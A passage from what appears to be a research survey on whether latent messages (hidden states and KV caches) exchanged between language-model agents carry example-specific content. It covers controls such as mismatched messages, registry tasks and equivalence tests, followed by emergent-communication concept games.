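| QASC | 72.6% | 46.8% | 80.8% | +8.2 | −25.8 | +34.0 |

The synthetic task, with 2,000 test examples, gives strong evidence that the message's content reaches the receiver. Almost the entire gain disappeared with mismatched messages, and the 95% interval for the effect of content is 61.5 to 65.8 points. Accuracy was near chance when the message was replaced with zeros, random numbers with matched mean and variance, or the receiver's own message.

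Gazzaev and colleagues also changed a single fact on the sender's side. The receiver then changed its answer in 89.4% of examples and gave the answer that followed from the new fact in 72.9%. The second figure equals the accuracy with matched messages, probably because of how they built the test. The examples come in pairs that differ only in one of the sender's facts, so the receiver's input is identical in both. Giving the receiver the message from the other example in the pair therefore repeats that example's matched run, so the substitution does not independently confirm the matched result.

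In the code task, the receiver scored below chance with mismatched messages because it always followed them. Gazzaev and colleagues chose messages from examples with a different correct code wherever possible, so the receiver gave a wrong code every time. The measured effect of content was therefore 100 points, although communicating improved accuracy by only 90.2 points.

QASC shows a much larger gap between these two figures. A simple model explains it. Suppose the receiver adopts the answer suggested by the message in a fraction f of questions and otherwise answers as it would alone, with 72.6% accuracy. Gazzaev and colleagues took each mismatched message from a question with a different answer label, so in this model it always suggests a wrong answer. Accuracy with mismatched messages is then

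(1 − f) × 0.726 = 0.468

which gives f = 0.355. If matched messages suggest the right answer with probability s, accuracy with them is

0.355 × s + 0.468 = 0.808

so s is 0.957. The 34-point difference is f × s, or how often the receiver follows the message multiplied by how often the message is right. The gain from communicating is f × (s − 0.726), or 8.2 points, because the receiver would often have been right anyway.

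If the matched messages were right only 72.6% of the time, no more often than the receiver alone, communicating would bring no gain in this model, but the difference between matched and mismatched messages would still be 25.8 points. That difference therefore measures how much the receiver relies on the content of the messages. The benefit of the channel is the difference between matched messages and no messages.

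Gazzaev and colleagues required mismatched messages to have a different label, which also contributes to the 34 points. If they had chosen the messages at random and the eight labels were equally common, about one in eight would have suggested the right label by chance. In the model, this would raise accuracy with mismatched messages from 46.8% to 51.2%. Cheng and colleagues, whose receivers often copied the answers in mismatched messages, did not require the labels to differ.

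On QASC, the messages may help the receiver by passing on the sender's answer rather than the missing fact. Gazzaev and colleagues trained the part that writes messages with a classifier that had to recover the answer label from them. At test time, the sender sees the question and all the options as well as its fact, so it can choose an answer and send the label. Replacing the sender's fact with an irrelevant one, while leaving the question unchanged, would help to distinguish these possibilities. If most of the gain remained, that part of the gain would not depend on the fact.

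The benefit of communicating also depended on timing. The QASC figures in the table come from runs with four exchanges. With one exchange just before the final answer, QASC accuracy was 87.8%, a gain of 15.2 points over no message. In the code task, accuracy with a single late exchange was only 10.8%, because the agent with the table has to learn which code to look up before it can reply.

### The controls in Interlat

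Interlat, which sends hidden states from a model's last layer, had several replacement controls. Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, trained receivers to carry out household tasks in ALFWorld with the help of a sender's plan, which arrived as hidden states. They tested the receivers on tasks in familiar and unfamiliar settings, which ALFWorld labels seen and unseen. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three runs:

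| Condition | Qwen 7B, seen | Qwen 7B, unseen | Qwen 0.5B, seen | Qwen 0.5B, unseen | Llama 8B, seen | Llama 8B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched message | 70.48 | 65.42 | 61.19 | 57.46 | 70.71 | 70.90 |
| Message removed | 62.14 | 62.19 | 50.48 | 44.03 | 63.57 | 58.40 |
| Mismatched message | 61.43 | 61.94 | 53.57 | 47.01 | 65.00 | 63.43 |
| Random, same mean and covariance | 65.71 | 64.93 | 44.52 | 34.33 | 60.71 | 64.93 |
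| Random, same covariance, mean removed | 60.00 | 61.94 | 13.81 | 13.18 | 57.86 | 66.42 |
| Separate model trained without plans | 65.71 | 62.69 | 57.14 | 50.25 | 67.18 | 70.34 |

Matched messages did better than mismatched ones in every column, by 3.5 to 10.5 points. This difference accounts for most of the gain over removing the message. For example, the smallest receiver gained 10.71 points on seen tasks, of which 3.09 remained with a mismatched message and 7.62 depended on having the right one.

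However, Du and colleagues trained the receivers to respond differently to matched and mismatched messages. One training goal increased the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the receiver's outputs for the two kinds of message, and another kept its outputs close to those it would give with the plan in text. According to Du and colleagues, the receiver could not distinguish the two kinds of message for about 2,200 training steps, then quickly learned to. Without the first goal, the 7B receiver completed only 58.81% of seen tasks with matched messages. The receiver may have needed that goal to use the plans, but training with it also caused part of the drop with mismatched messages.

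A comparison with models trained without plans avoids this problem and shows a smaller benefit. Matched messages raised success by 3.2 to 13.4 points over the same receiver with the message removed, but by only 0.6 to 7.2 points over a separately trained model. The difference is largest for Llama on unseen tasks, where the gain falls from 12.50 points to 0.56. Most of the apparent gain there came from removing a message that the receiver had been trained with.

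The random replacements gave less consistent results. They preserved the covariance of the hidden states, which describes how their numbers vary together, but none of the plan. When they also kept the original mean, the 7B receiver completed 64.93% of unseen tasks, compared with 65.42% with real messages. ALFWorld has 134 unseen tasks, so over three runs the difference is two attempts out of 402. Removing the mean reduced the 0.5B receiver's success on seen tasks to 13.81%, far below its score with no message. A researcher who ran only that last test could easily mistake the damage from unfamiliar numbers for the loss of a plan.

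Du and colleagues write that performance falls further with random numbers than with mismatched messages. This holds for the 0.5B receiver, but the 7B receiver did better with random numbers that kept the mean than with mismatched messages. With white noise, the 0.5B receiver completed 57.21% of unseen tasks, almost as many as with real messages. Their description does not make clear whether they replaced the message with noise or added noise to it. If they added it, much of the plan may have survived.

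In a table comparing their work with earlier studies, Zhang and Emu wrongly mark Interlat as having no intervention on the message and no test of content specific to the example. In Interlat, Du and colleagues replaced the message in several ways, and Zhang and Emu use the same comparison of matched and mismatched messages to define content-attributable gain. Of the tests in the table, Du and colleagues lacked only an equivalence test and a self-generated message with matched computation.

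## Tasks the receiver cannot solve alone, and how to read a null result

If the receiver does as well with a message from another example as with the right one, the channel may carry nothing about the example, or it may carry information that the receiver didn't need. Qwen3-8B solves about 93% of the school maths problems in GSM8K without any message, so even a perfect copy of another model's reasoning could add little. Swapping messages on such a test therefore cannot show which explanation is right.

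A null result can mean that communication failed or that the receiver did not need the messages. Researchers can tell which by giving the sender facts that the receiver needs and cannot get any other way. If matched messages then raise accuracy far above what the receiver can reach alone, the channel works, and a null result on an ordinary test probably means that the receiver did not need it. If accuracy stays low, the channel loses the facts or the receiver cannot use them.

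### Facts that only the sender has

Hiding a text from the receiver does not ensure that it needs the message, because it may already know what the text says. In *KVComm*, Shi, Chiesa and colleagues (2025) gave the sender a passage and the receiver a question about it. On HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, three receivers still scored between 0.13 and 0.23 without a message, where 1 means the answer has exactly the right words.

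Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing new facts for every example. Their program makes up strings of seven letters and pairs them in a registry of four lines, one of which was "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel". The other three pairs in this table are made up for illustration:

| Option | Name | Signal word |
|---|---|---|
| A | dakmelu | poritax |
| B | invyqqz | zevrlel |
| C | subofen | wiktaro |
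| D | ralgipo | mexudan |

The sender reads the registry. The receiver sees only a question asking which of four names keeps the signal word zevrlel, with the names as options A to D. The right answer is B, invyqqz, but nothing in the question connects that name with zevrlel, and no model can have learned the connection in training. If the four options are equally likely, the receiver lacks 2 bits, and without a message it can be right only one time in four on average.

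A mismatched message comes from a different registry. As described earlier, receivers often followed such messages to a wrong answer, which pushed their scores below chance. Cheng and colleagues therefore added an irrelevant message, for which the sender read a registry in the same format that could not answer the question. This removes the needed fact but keeps the sender's ordinary processing of a registry. The table gives average accuracy over three runs of 500 questions each, with copies of the same model as sender and receiver:

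| Model | Matched | Irrelevant | Mismatched | Zeros | Facts as text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 99.7% | 22.7% | 8.9% | 3.7% | 98.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100.0% | 24.3% | 11.1% | 1.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99.9% | 22.7% | 13.7% | 9.3% | 100.0% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 85.1% | 24.1% | 24.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| phi-4 | 99.9% | 23.5% | 12.9% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

With matched messages, Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in every run. With irrelevant messages, it got 117 to 126 right, about what guessing would give. The models communicated through LatentMAS, the system from the earlier swaps on maths and science questions, so its channel can carry facts about a particular example.

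A registry might be unusually easy to pass on because it resembles a lookup table. Cheng and colleagues therefore repeated the test with Qwen3-8B on the paragraph questions mentioned earlier, which state the invented facts in four sentences of prose. Since simple uninformed rules reach 28.6% on these questions, they decided in advance that the result would count only if the receiver scored no more than 31% with the irrelevant messages and with the zeroed ones.

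Matched messages again gave 500 correct answers in every run, and irrelevant ones gave 20 to 31. Only about a fifth of the answers with irrelevant messages were readable, but this cannot explain the difference, because the score would have been at most 87% even if every unreadable answer had been correct. However, the paragraphs all followed one template, so the result may not hold for documents written by people.

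Cheng and colleagues also varied how much the receiver needed the message within a single task. They put the registry in the receiver's own prompt and added a matched, irrelevant or mismatched message. The receiver answered all 500 questions correctly with each type of message, so the message stopped mattering once the receiver had the facts. Because accuracy could not rise above 100%, this version could only have detected messages that lowered it. Cheng and colleagues therefore say the result supports their explanation but does not establish it.

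The synthetic task of Gazzaev and colleagues uses paired examples in which the receiver's input is the same but the right answers differ. A receiver that ignores the message and always answers the same input in the same way can therefore get at most one of each pair right, however well it has learned the regularities of the task.

### Which part of the message carried the facts

Zou, Qiu and colleagues (*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, 2025) designed LatentMAS to let agents reason without writing words. An agent takes the hidden state from its last layer, adjusts it to resemble an ordinary input, and feeds it back in as the next input. After up to 80 of these steps, which they call latent thoughts, the agent passes its KV cache to the next agent. They prove that the next agent's output is the same as if it had received the previous agent's outputs directly, and describe the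 transfer as lossless.

The theorem is about what the cache preserves, and the cache also contains entries for the text the sender read. A receiver could therefore find zevrlel in the stored registry without using any latent thoughts. LatentMAS has another setting that discards the text entries and keeps only the newest latent thoughts. In the registry test, accuracy under this setting fell to about 3.5% for both matched and mismatched messages. That drop is consistent with the facts normally travelling in the stored text, but only about 19% of the answers were readable, so the setting may have disrupted the receiver instead. The perfect scores show that the whole cache transmits facts, but not whether the latent thoughts contribute.

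### Positive controls

A message may fail to help because of a fault in the task or in the software that reads the answers. A positive control checks for such faults by using a condition that should succeed if everything except the channel works. In these experiments, the control puts the sender's facts into the receiver's prompt as plain text. Mistral-Nemo-12B scored 99.9% with plain text but only 85.1% with matched latent messages, so the model could do the task, but the transfer lost some of the information.

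The control can also show that a set-up is unfit for testing. With Llama-3.2-3B, all 100 trial outputs were repeated text fragments, even though the facts were in the prompt. Cheng and colleagues traced the problem to a rescaling in LatentMAS that shrank the model's hidden states roughly 83-fold before feeding them back. The model wrote normally without the rescaling, and a single latent step was enough to break its output. They reported no conclusion about whether messages carry information in that model, because equal scores for matched and mismatched messages would have been meaningless.

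Supplying the facts as text gives the receiver a perfect copy of what it needs, whereas a sender writing a real message would have to decide what to include. This makes it an unfair comparison between text and latent messages. The registry test as a whole serves as a similar check on the experiments on ordinary benchmarks, by showing that swapping caches can detect an effect of content if there is one.

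### Testing that an effect is small

A standard significance test measures how surprising the data would be if the true difference were zero. Suppose matched messages score 2 points higher than mismatched ones, with a 95% interval from −3 to 7. The result is not significant, but a true difference of 6 points is still compatible with the data. A non-significant result means only that the experiment did not rule out zero, and a small enough experiment will almost never rule it out.

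An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the true difference is at least as large as some margin δ in one direction or the other. The usual method uses two one-sided tests, known together as TOST. If d is the measured difference and SE its standard error, they calculate

t₁ = (d + δ) / SE and t₂ = (d − δ) / SE

The researcher runs two one-sided tests. The first rejects a true difference of −δ or lower if the observed difference is far enough above −δ, and the second rejects a true difference of +δ or higher if the observed difference is far enough below +δ. If both tests reject, the researcher can conclude that the true difference lies between −δ and +δ.

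Cheng and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on GSM8K in five runs, and the differences between matched and mismatched messages were 1.4, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0 and 0.8 points. Their average is 1.52 and the standard error is 0.206. With a margin of 2.8 points, t₁ is 21.0 and t₂ is −6.2. For five runs, t₁ must be above 2.13 and t₂ below −2.13 at the 5% level, so the difference passes both tests. Checking that the 90% interval, here 1.08 to 1.96, lies between −2.8 and 2.8 is equivalent to running both tests.

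The same difference is also significantly above zero, since 1.52 / 0.206 is 7.4. The two findings are compatible because the right message did help, but by less than 2.8 points.

### Choosing the margin

The margin should be the smallest effect that would matter, and researchers have to fix it before they see the results. Cheng and colleagues chose 2.8 points because Zou and colleagues report an average gain of 2.8% over agents that exchange text. They reason that if the right message adds less than this, its content cannot account for the gain people attribute to it.

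This margin is probably too generous. In Zou and colleagues' results for agents working in sequence, the average gain over text is only about 1.5 points across 24 combinations of Qwen model and test, so the 2.8% was probably a relative improvement. Across the seven combinations that Cheng and colleagues tested, the average gain is 0.5 points, and latent messages did worse than text in three of them. The 2.8% also comes from comparing latent messages with text, rather than the right latent message with a wrong one.

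Cheng and colleagues considered a separate margin for each combination but rejected the idea because a negative gain cannot serve as a margin and the individual figures have no measure of uncertainty. They also report how many of the seven intervals fit within narrower margins: six at 2 points, four at 1.5, two at 1 and none at 0.5. For readers who regard a one-point gain as important, most of the results are therefore undecided.

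### Results on standard benchmarks

On GSM8K, ARC-Challenge and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, sender and receiver get the same question, so the sender has no facts of its own. Cheng and colleagues ran each combination of model and test five times with 500 questions. Differences are in percentage points:

| Model | Test | Matched | Mismatched | Difference | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
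| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 90.76% | 89.24% | +1.52 | 1.08 to 1.96 |
| Qwen3-4B | ARC-Challenge | 88.28% | 88.08% | +0.20 | −1.19 to 1.59 |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 93.68% | 93.68% | 0.00 | −0.98 to 0.98 |
| Qwen3-8B | ARC-Challenge | 96.60% | 96.96% | −0.36 | −1.08 to 0.36 |
| Qwen3-8B | MedQA | 75.20% | 74.80% | +0.40 | −1.34 to 2.14 |
| Qwen3-14B | GSM8K | 93.56% | 94.00% | −0.44 | −1.06 to 0.18 |
| Qwen3-14B | ARC-Challenge | 96.40% | 96.44% | −0.04 | −0.66 to 0.58 |
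| Mistral-Nemo-12B | GSM8K | 79.20% | 80.32% | −1.12 | −2.55 to 0.31 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | ARC-Challenge | 13.44% | 14.32% | −0.88 | −2.74 to 0.98 |

All seven Qwen results pass the equivalence test at a margin of 2.8 points. Both Mistral intervals also lie inside the margin, but Cheng and colleagues do not claim equivalence for that model. Because they ran two tests on it, they applied the Holm correction, a rule they had fixed in advance. The correction doubles the smaller of the two p-values from 0.033 to 0.067, which is above the 5% threshold.

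The intervals reflect only the randomness in the receiver's choice of words, because every run used the same 500 questions and the same mismatched messages. Cheng and colleagues therefore also resampled the questions. This gave wider 95% intervals, for example 0.32 to 2.72 for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, but for the Qwen models they all stay within 2.8 points. These intervals may still be too narrow for predicting results on new questions, because the questions were resampled separately in each run, as if the five runs had used different ones.

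Most of the GSM8K and ARC-Challenge questions come from the part of each dataset that developers use for training. If a receiver had memorised the answers, messages could not help it. Cheng and colleagues checked this for Qwen3-8B with 500 official GSM8K test questions. Scores were 0.64 points lower with matched messages than with mismatched ones, so memorisation is an unlikely reason for the null result. Only 7 of the 500 GSM8K questions got a mismatched message from a question with the same answer, so shared answers are unlikely to explain it either.

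On the medical questions, where zeros cost 14.7 points and a mismatched message only 0.4, a further condition with no message at all divides the larger figure into three parts:

| Condition | Accuracy | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 60.52% | |
| No message | 64.20% | +3.68 |
| Mismatched message | 74.80% | +10.60 |
| Matched message | 75.20% | +0.40 |

The first step is damage the zeros do to the receiver. The second is the benefit of having a real message about any medical question, and much of that benefit may come from the format of the answers. Without a message, 554 of 2,500 answers were unreadable and so counted as wrong, compared with 34 with matched messages. Among the readable answers, accuracy was higher without a message, at about 82% compared with 76%. This doesn't prove that messages made the reasoning worse, since the receiver may have failed to finish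 mainly on the harder questions.

A message can also do harm whatever its content. On ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-4B scored 95.64% without a message and about 88% with either kind.

These results cover three of the nine benchmarks that Zou and colleagues used. The largest gains Zou and colleagues list for agents in sequence are 5.1 and 5.4 points, on two sets of programming problems. Both sets have fewer than 500 problems, too few for Cheng and colleagues' design, so the effect of message content on these problems remains untested.

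### How a flat average can hide influence

Even a tight bound on the average benefit doesn't show that the receiver ignored the message. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Accuracy*, had three copies of Qwen3-4B answer MedQA questions independently. Each copy then reconsidered its answer, either alone or with a message from one of the others through an adapted form of LatentMAS. Estimated accuracy was 69.89% with messages and 70.28% without, so the channel appeared to do almost nothing. The results look very different for pairs in which only one of the two had been right at first:

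| First answers | Receiver right in the end, no message | Receiver right in the end, with message |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver wrong, sender right | 6.9% | 69.8% |
| Receiver right, sender wrong | 98.3% | 32.8% |

With messages, receivers corrected most of their errors when the sender was right and gave up most of their correct answers when the sender was wrong. Each copy acts as both sender and receiver, so the two kinds of pair are equally common and the effects nearly cancel.

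A mismatched message would presumably have left most first answers unchanged. If so, accuracy would have been almost equal with matched and mismatched messages, even though the receiver relied heavily on the matched ones. The equivalence results therefore limit how much the matched content could have improved accuracy overall, but not how much the receiver used it. Counting how many answers the message corrects and how many it spoils would distinguish use from net benefit.

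### Three systems with the same test

Cheng and colleagues also gave the registry test to two other systems that pass KV caches, KVComm and *Cache-to-Cache*, or C2C. The receiver was Qwen3-8B each time, again with three runs of 500 questions:

| System | Matched | Mismatched | Irrelevant | Zeros | Facts as text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 100.0% | 11.1% | 24.3% | 1.8% | 100.0% |
| KVComm | 31.6% | 22.6% | 23.8% | 24.3% | 99.8% |
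| C2C | 23.0% | 22.7% | 21.3% | 6.0% | 99.8% |

KVComm saves computation by sending the keys and values from only some of the sender's layers. It chooses the layers with a score that combines how much the receiver attends to the passage in each layer with a preference for layers around a certain depth. In this test, it sent the keys and values from 11 of 36 layers. Matched messages beat every control in every run, so the receiver got some of the facts, but the gain over irrelevant messages was about a tenth of LatentMAS's.

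The small number of layers may be the main reason transfer was only partial. In tests by Shi and colleagues with a pair of Qwen2.5-7B models, the receiver scored 0.13 on HotpotQA without a message and 0.53 when it could read the passage itself. With a message, it scored 0.02 when 30% of the layers were shared and 0.41 when 70% were. In a pair of Falcon models, the receiver scored 0.59 with 30% of the layers, compared with 0.21 without a message. The partial transfer therefore applies to one model and one setting, not to KVComm in general.

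Cheng and colleagues had to adapt KVComm to Qwen3-8B. They chose the layers using 100 other registry examples, which should have favoured the system. They did not test it on questions the receiver could answer alone, so they draw no conclusion about whether its messages matter less for those questions.

With C2C, matched messages did no better than the controls that contained a real message. The differences between matched and mismatched messages were +2.0, +0.6 and −1.8 points. The channel did affect accuracy, since zeros lowered it to 6%, 17 points below the score with matched messages. The paragraph version gave similar differences (−0.2, −0.2 and +2.6 points), so the registry's odd format probably doesn't explain the null result.

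Cheng and colleagues describe this as no detected transfer. They do not claim equivalence, because they had only three runs and set no equivalence margin. The calculation they used for the benchmarks would give a 90% interval of about −3.0 to 3.5 points for the registry test. The whole interval is well below the 9-point difference they found for KVComm, but it does not rule out a small effect.

The design of C2C may explain the failure. Fu and colleagues trained its connecting network with both models reading the same text, and the network combines their caches for matching pieces of that text. It never had to pass on a fact that the receiver had not seen. Passing on such facts is outside its normal use, so failing at it doesn't rule out that C2C conveys a different interpretation of a question both models have read. However, there is little sign that it does, since nearly all of the gain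 remained when Wu and colleagues swapped in the wrong messages on shared questions.

Cheng and colleagues also tested different models from those behind C2C's best-known results. Fu and colleagues got their main results with a much smaller receiver, Qwen3-0.6B, and report smaller gains for larger receivers. The pair that Cheng and colleagues tested, with Qwen2.5-7B as sender, appears in Fu and colleagues' paper only as one point in a chart. Cheng and colleagues therefore say that their result does not mean the published gains are an artefact. They also warn against ranking the three designs by this test, since they tried only one released or adapted version of each.

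### Do the two audits disagree?

Cheng and colleagues and Zhang and Emu both swapped messages in LatentMAS with Qwen3-4B on GSM8K. The first group found that the right message added 1.52 points compared with a wrong one, and the second found 5.17. The two experiments differed in several ways:

| | Cheng and colleagues | Zhang and Emu |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 500 | 100 |
| Runs | 5 | 3 |
| Part of GSM8K | Training | Test |
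| Mismatched messages per question | 1 | 4 |
| Matched − no message | −1.60 | −1.00 |
| Mismatched − no message | −3.12 | −6.17 |
| Matched − mismatched | +1.52 | +5.17 |
| Equivalence margin | 2.8 points | 1 point |

In both experiments, having the channel made the receiver slightly worse overall, a wrong message made it worse still, and the right content recovered part of the loss. The two estimates for the right content differ by 3.65 points, or a net difference of about 11 answers out of 300 in Zhang and Emu's experiment.

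Zhang and Emu show the interval for their 5.17-point estimate only in a chart, where it excludes zero. Their MATH-500 interval gives a rough idea of its width. With 60 questions answered once, that interval extended about 6 points either side of the estimate. If the GSM8K results vary as much, the interval for 100 questions answered three times would extend 2.7 to 4.7 points either side, depending on how independent the repeated answers are. Its lower end would be between 0.5 and 2.5 points. The wider interval from Cheng and colleagues ends at 2.72, so the two probably overlap, and sampling error could account for much of the difference between the two results.

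Differences in setup may explain some of the remaining difference in results. Cheng and colleagues passed the cache from a single sender directly to the receiver, while Zhang and Emu's definition of the sender allows for several agents working one after another, as in the original system. A longer chain would put more material about the wrong problem into a mismatched message, which could make it more disruptive. Unlike Cheng and colleagues, Zhang and Emu also chose mismatched messages of similar length. Neither team varied these settings on the same questions, so their effect is unknown.

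The two papers' conclusions differ more than their data do because they use different equivalence margins. Cheng and colleagues call the effect equivalent to zero within 2.8 points, while Zhang and Emu say they cannot establish equivalence within 1 point. Cheng and colleagues could not have established equivalence within 1 point either, since their whole interval, from 1.08 to 1.96, is above 1. Both experiments therefore suggest that the right content gives this model a small benefit on GSM8K, and the larger experiment gives the better estimate of its size.

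With Qwen3-8B, Cheng and colleagues found a difference of 0.00, with an interval of about one point on either side. The negative effect of content that Zhang and Emu measured for this model on 60 questions may therefore be largely due to chance.

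## Tasks that test whether a concept gets across

The registry questions test whether a channel can carry a particular fact. A concept such as "red triangle" is harder to test because it applies to any number of pictures. A message can lead the receiver to the right picture without conveying what red triangles have in common. The main tasks that researchers use differ in which of these shortcuts they close:

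| Task | What the agents see | Shortcut it closes | Shortcut it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference game | Both see the same picture of a red triangle | Naming the target's place in the line-up | Describing any detail of that picture |
| Reference game with separate pictures | Each sees a different red triangle | Details that only one picture has | Memorising a label for each category |
| Set reference game | Both see the same group of red triangles | Details of a single picture | Details that this group happens to share |
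| Concept game | Each sees a different group of red triangles | Accidental details of either group | Conveying only part of the concept |
| Hierarchical reference game | The sender sees an object and which attributes matter; the receiver sees candidates | Listing every attribute of the object | An arbitrary name for each concept |
| Reconstruction game | The sender sees an object; the receiver sees only the message | Naming whatever sets the target apart from the other candidates | An arbitrary name for each object |

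### Reference, set and concept games compared

In 2021, Mu and Goodman compared three of these tasks using the same kind of networks. They used two datasets. ShapeWorld, the source of the coloured shapes mentioned earlier, has five shapes in six colours, and the other dataset has photographs of 200 bird species. Each ShapeWorld game had 10 targets and 10 distractors, and each bird game had 5 of each, so chance accuracy was always 50%. In the reference game, all the targets were copies of one picture.

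The ShapeWorld reference game covered the 30 combinations of colour and shape. The set and concept games covered 312 concepts, including "red", "not red" and "red or triangle". A reference game cannot test "red" by itself, because a single red target also has a shape and the message might describe both. Mu and Goodman kept a fifth of the concepts out of training and trained five pairs of agents for each game:

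| Pictures | Game | Accuracy, seen concepts | Accuracy, unseen concepts | Entropy of messages for a given concept | Adjusted mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShapeWorld | Reference | 97% | 98% | 7.3 | 0.04 |
| ShapeWorld | Set | 92% | 87% | 3.9 | 0.59 |
| ShapeWorld | Concept | 88% | 75% | 2.4 | 0.66 |
| Birds | Reference | 93% | 89% | 5.9 | 0.05 |
| Birds | Set | 89% | 78% | 5.2 | 0.17 |
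| Birds | Concept | 88% | 73% | 4.1 | 0.26 |

The reference game gives the highest accuracy and the least systematic code because many different messages work. Suppose the target is a red triangle, slightly orange, near the top left corner. The receiver has the same picture, so the sender can describe the shade, the position or some pattern of pixels that no person would notice. The task doesn't require the sender to use the same message for another red triangle.

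In the concept game, describing where the sender's triangles are doesn't help the receiver, whose triangles are somewhere else. The sender has to work out what its targets share, and the receiver has to apply the description to new pictures. Either step can go wrong, which lowers accuracy, but the messages are more consistent. For red triangles, senders in one concept game mostly used the same sequence, transcribed by Mu and Goodman as "deeee".

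The 23-point difference in accuracy on unseen ShapeWorld concepts overstates how much harder it is to share a concept than a picture, because only the set and concept games included negations and alternatives. The agents' code was still imperfect, since receivers were 99.8% accurate when Mu and Goodman gave them the true description of each concept instead of a sender's message. For birds, receivers given captions written by people were only 79% accurate on seen species and 71% on unseen ones, slightly less than the concept-game agents. Each caption described one photograph, so it may have left out what was typical of the species.

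A high score in a concept game can also hide a missing half of the concept. Mu and Goodman noticed that agents in the ShapeWorld set and concept games tended to get stuck at about 83% because they used colour and ignored shape. The choice of distractors explains this figure. For "red triangle", a third of the distractors are red but have another shape, a third are triangles of another colour, and a third are neither. A receiver that knows only "red" accepts all the targets and wrongly accepts a third of the distractors, so its accuracy is

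½ × 1 + ½ × ⅔ = 83.3%

Mu and Goodman reduced the problem by making senders choose some of their symbols at random during training, so that they explored more codes. The score from naming each part of a concept alone is worth calculating before running such an experiment. If all the distractors had differed from the targets in colour, naming only the colour would have scored 100%.

### Moving agents to another game

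Mu and Goodman also tested the agents on the other games without further training. They tested the ShapeWorld agents from the reference game only on the 30 combinations of colour and shape, so these agents did not face unfamiliar kinds of concept.

| Pictures | Trained on | Tested on reference | Tested on set | Tested on concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShapeWorld | Reference | 98% | 56% | 50% |
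| ShapeWorld | Set | 91% | 90% | 90% |
| ShapeWorld | Concept | 83% | 83% | 82% |
| Birds | Reference | 91% | 64% | 56% |
| Birds | Set | 85% | 84% | 75% |
| Birds | Concept | 82% | 78% | 82% |

The first row is the strongest evidence that agents can succeed in a reference game without the concept. Agents that were almost always right about a red triangle did no better than chance when the receiver saw different red triangles.

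Agents trained on sets did much better. With ShapeWorld, they lost nothing when sender and receiver saw different pictures, so they evidently did not rely on details of the shared group. With birds, they lost nine points, which suggests that their code partly depended on the particular photographs. The set-trained ShapeWorld agents also outscored the concept-trained ones at the concept game, perhaps because shared pictures make a code easier to learn. However, scores varied by several points between the five runs.

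### Conveying only the attributes that matter

People usually mention only what a listener needs. Ohmer, Duda and Bruni (2022) based a game on this in *Emergence of hierarchical reference systems in multi-agent communication*. The sender gets an object, such as a red dotted triangle, and a list marking each attribute as relevant or irrelevant. If only colour and shape are relevant, the concept is "red triangle". The receiver must then find a red triangle of any pattern among ten distractors. Each distractor lacks exactly one relevant attribute, so it might be a red circle or a blue triangle.

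Naming only the colour leaves the receiver with several red candidates. Listing every feature also fails if the message doesn't indicate that the pattern is irrelevant, because a red dotted circle matches "red dotted triangle" as well as a red striped triangle does.

The agents' accuracies were far above the chance level of about 9%. For more general concepts, they sent shorter messages or repeated the symbols for relevant attributes. In most of the datasets, they also used between one and three symbols mainly in messages about general concepts, apparently to mean something like "any", although the game didn't require such symbols.

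Ohmer and colleagues tested whether the agents could ignore an attribute value that had always been relevant in training. An agent might have learned to ignore blue and green, but never red. Accuracy was 84.8% for objects with three attributes of 16 values each and 94.4% for four attributes of eight values. Agents did worse at this than at describing new objects in all but one dataset. They received the attributes as lists instead of pictures, and the sender was told which ones mattered, so the game tests whether agents can express a concept but not whether they can form one from examples.

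### Reconstructing the object without candidates

In a reconstruction game, the receiver has no candidates to choose from and must produce the object from the message alone. Anand and colleagues place this game at one end of a scale, because a reference game becomes more like it as the number of candidates grows.

Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, proved that the two ends reward different codes. Suppose a sender has four messages and assigns every possible picture to one of them at random, using each equally often. The receiver knows the assignment and has to choose between two candidates. Three times in four, the distractor belongs to a different message and the receiver is certain of the answer. Otherwise it guesses, so its accuracy is

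¾ + ¼ × ½ = 87.5%

No code with four messages can do better, even one that gives all red triangles the same message. A code could therefore use the same message for a red triangle, a green circle and a white square without doing worse.

In the reconstruction game, such a code increases the receiver's error. The receiver's best answer to a message is the average of all the objects that share it, and the error depends on how far those objects lie from that average, so grouping similar objects reduces it. Ben Zion and colleagues prove that every optimal code groups similar objects, provided that the receiver can learn any rule and the sender has at least one such code available.

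Their experiments support the proof. When agents trained on reconstructing pictures of coloured shapes, the pictures that shared a message varied 48% less than they would if messages were assigned at random. When agents trained on choosing the target among candidates, the reduction was only 18%, but they picked the target out of 41 candidates 62% of the time, compared with 32% for agents trained on reconstruction. With handwritten digits, agents trained on reconstruction did better on both measures, so a more systematic code does not always come with a lower score at picking the target.

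In the proof, objects are similar if the numbers that represent them are close together. If those numbers are raw pixel values, a red triangle and a red circle in the same place may be closer together than two red triangles in opposite corners. A reconstruction code could then convey position first and shape last.

### What to keep out of training

A network might also memorise an arbitrary message for everything it has seen. Researchers check for this by testing on new material, but three different tests often go by similar names:

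| Test | Seen in training | Seen only in the test | What passing rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| New object | Some red triangles | Other red triangles | Memorising individual pictures |
| New combination | Red circles, blue triangles | Red triangles | An arbitrary name for each combination |
| New concept | Circles and squares in all colours | Triangles | A fixed list of known concepts |

A sender that uses "q" for red triangles and "z" for blue ones can pass the first test. It fails the second because it has no name for a combination it hasn't encountered, and the receiver could not understand a new name. To pass the second test, the agents need something like separate signs for red and for triangle, or another regularity that both can extend to new combinations.

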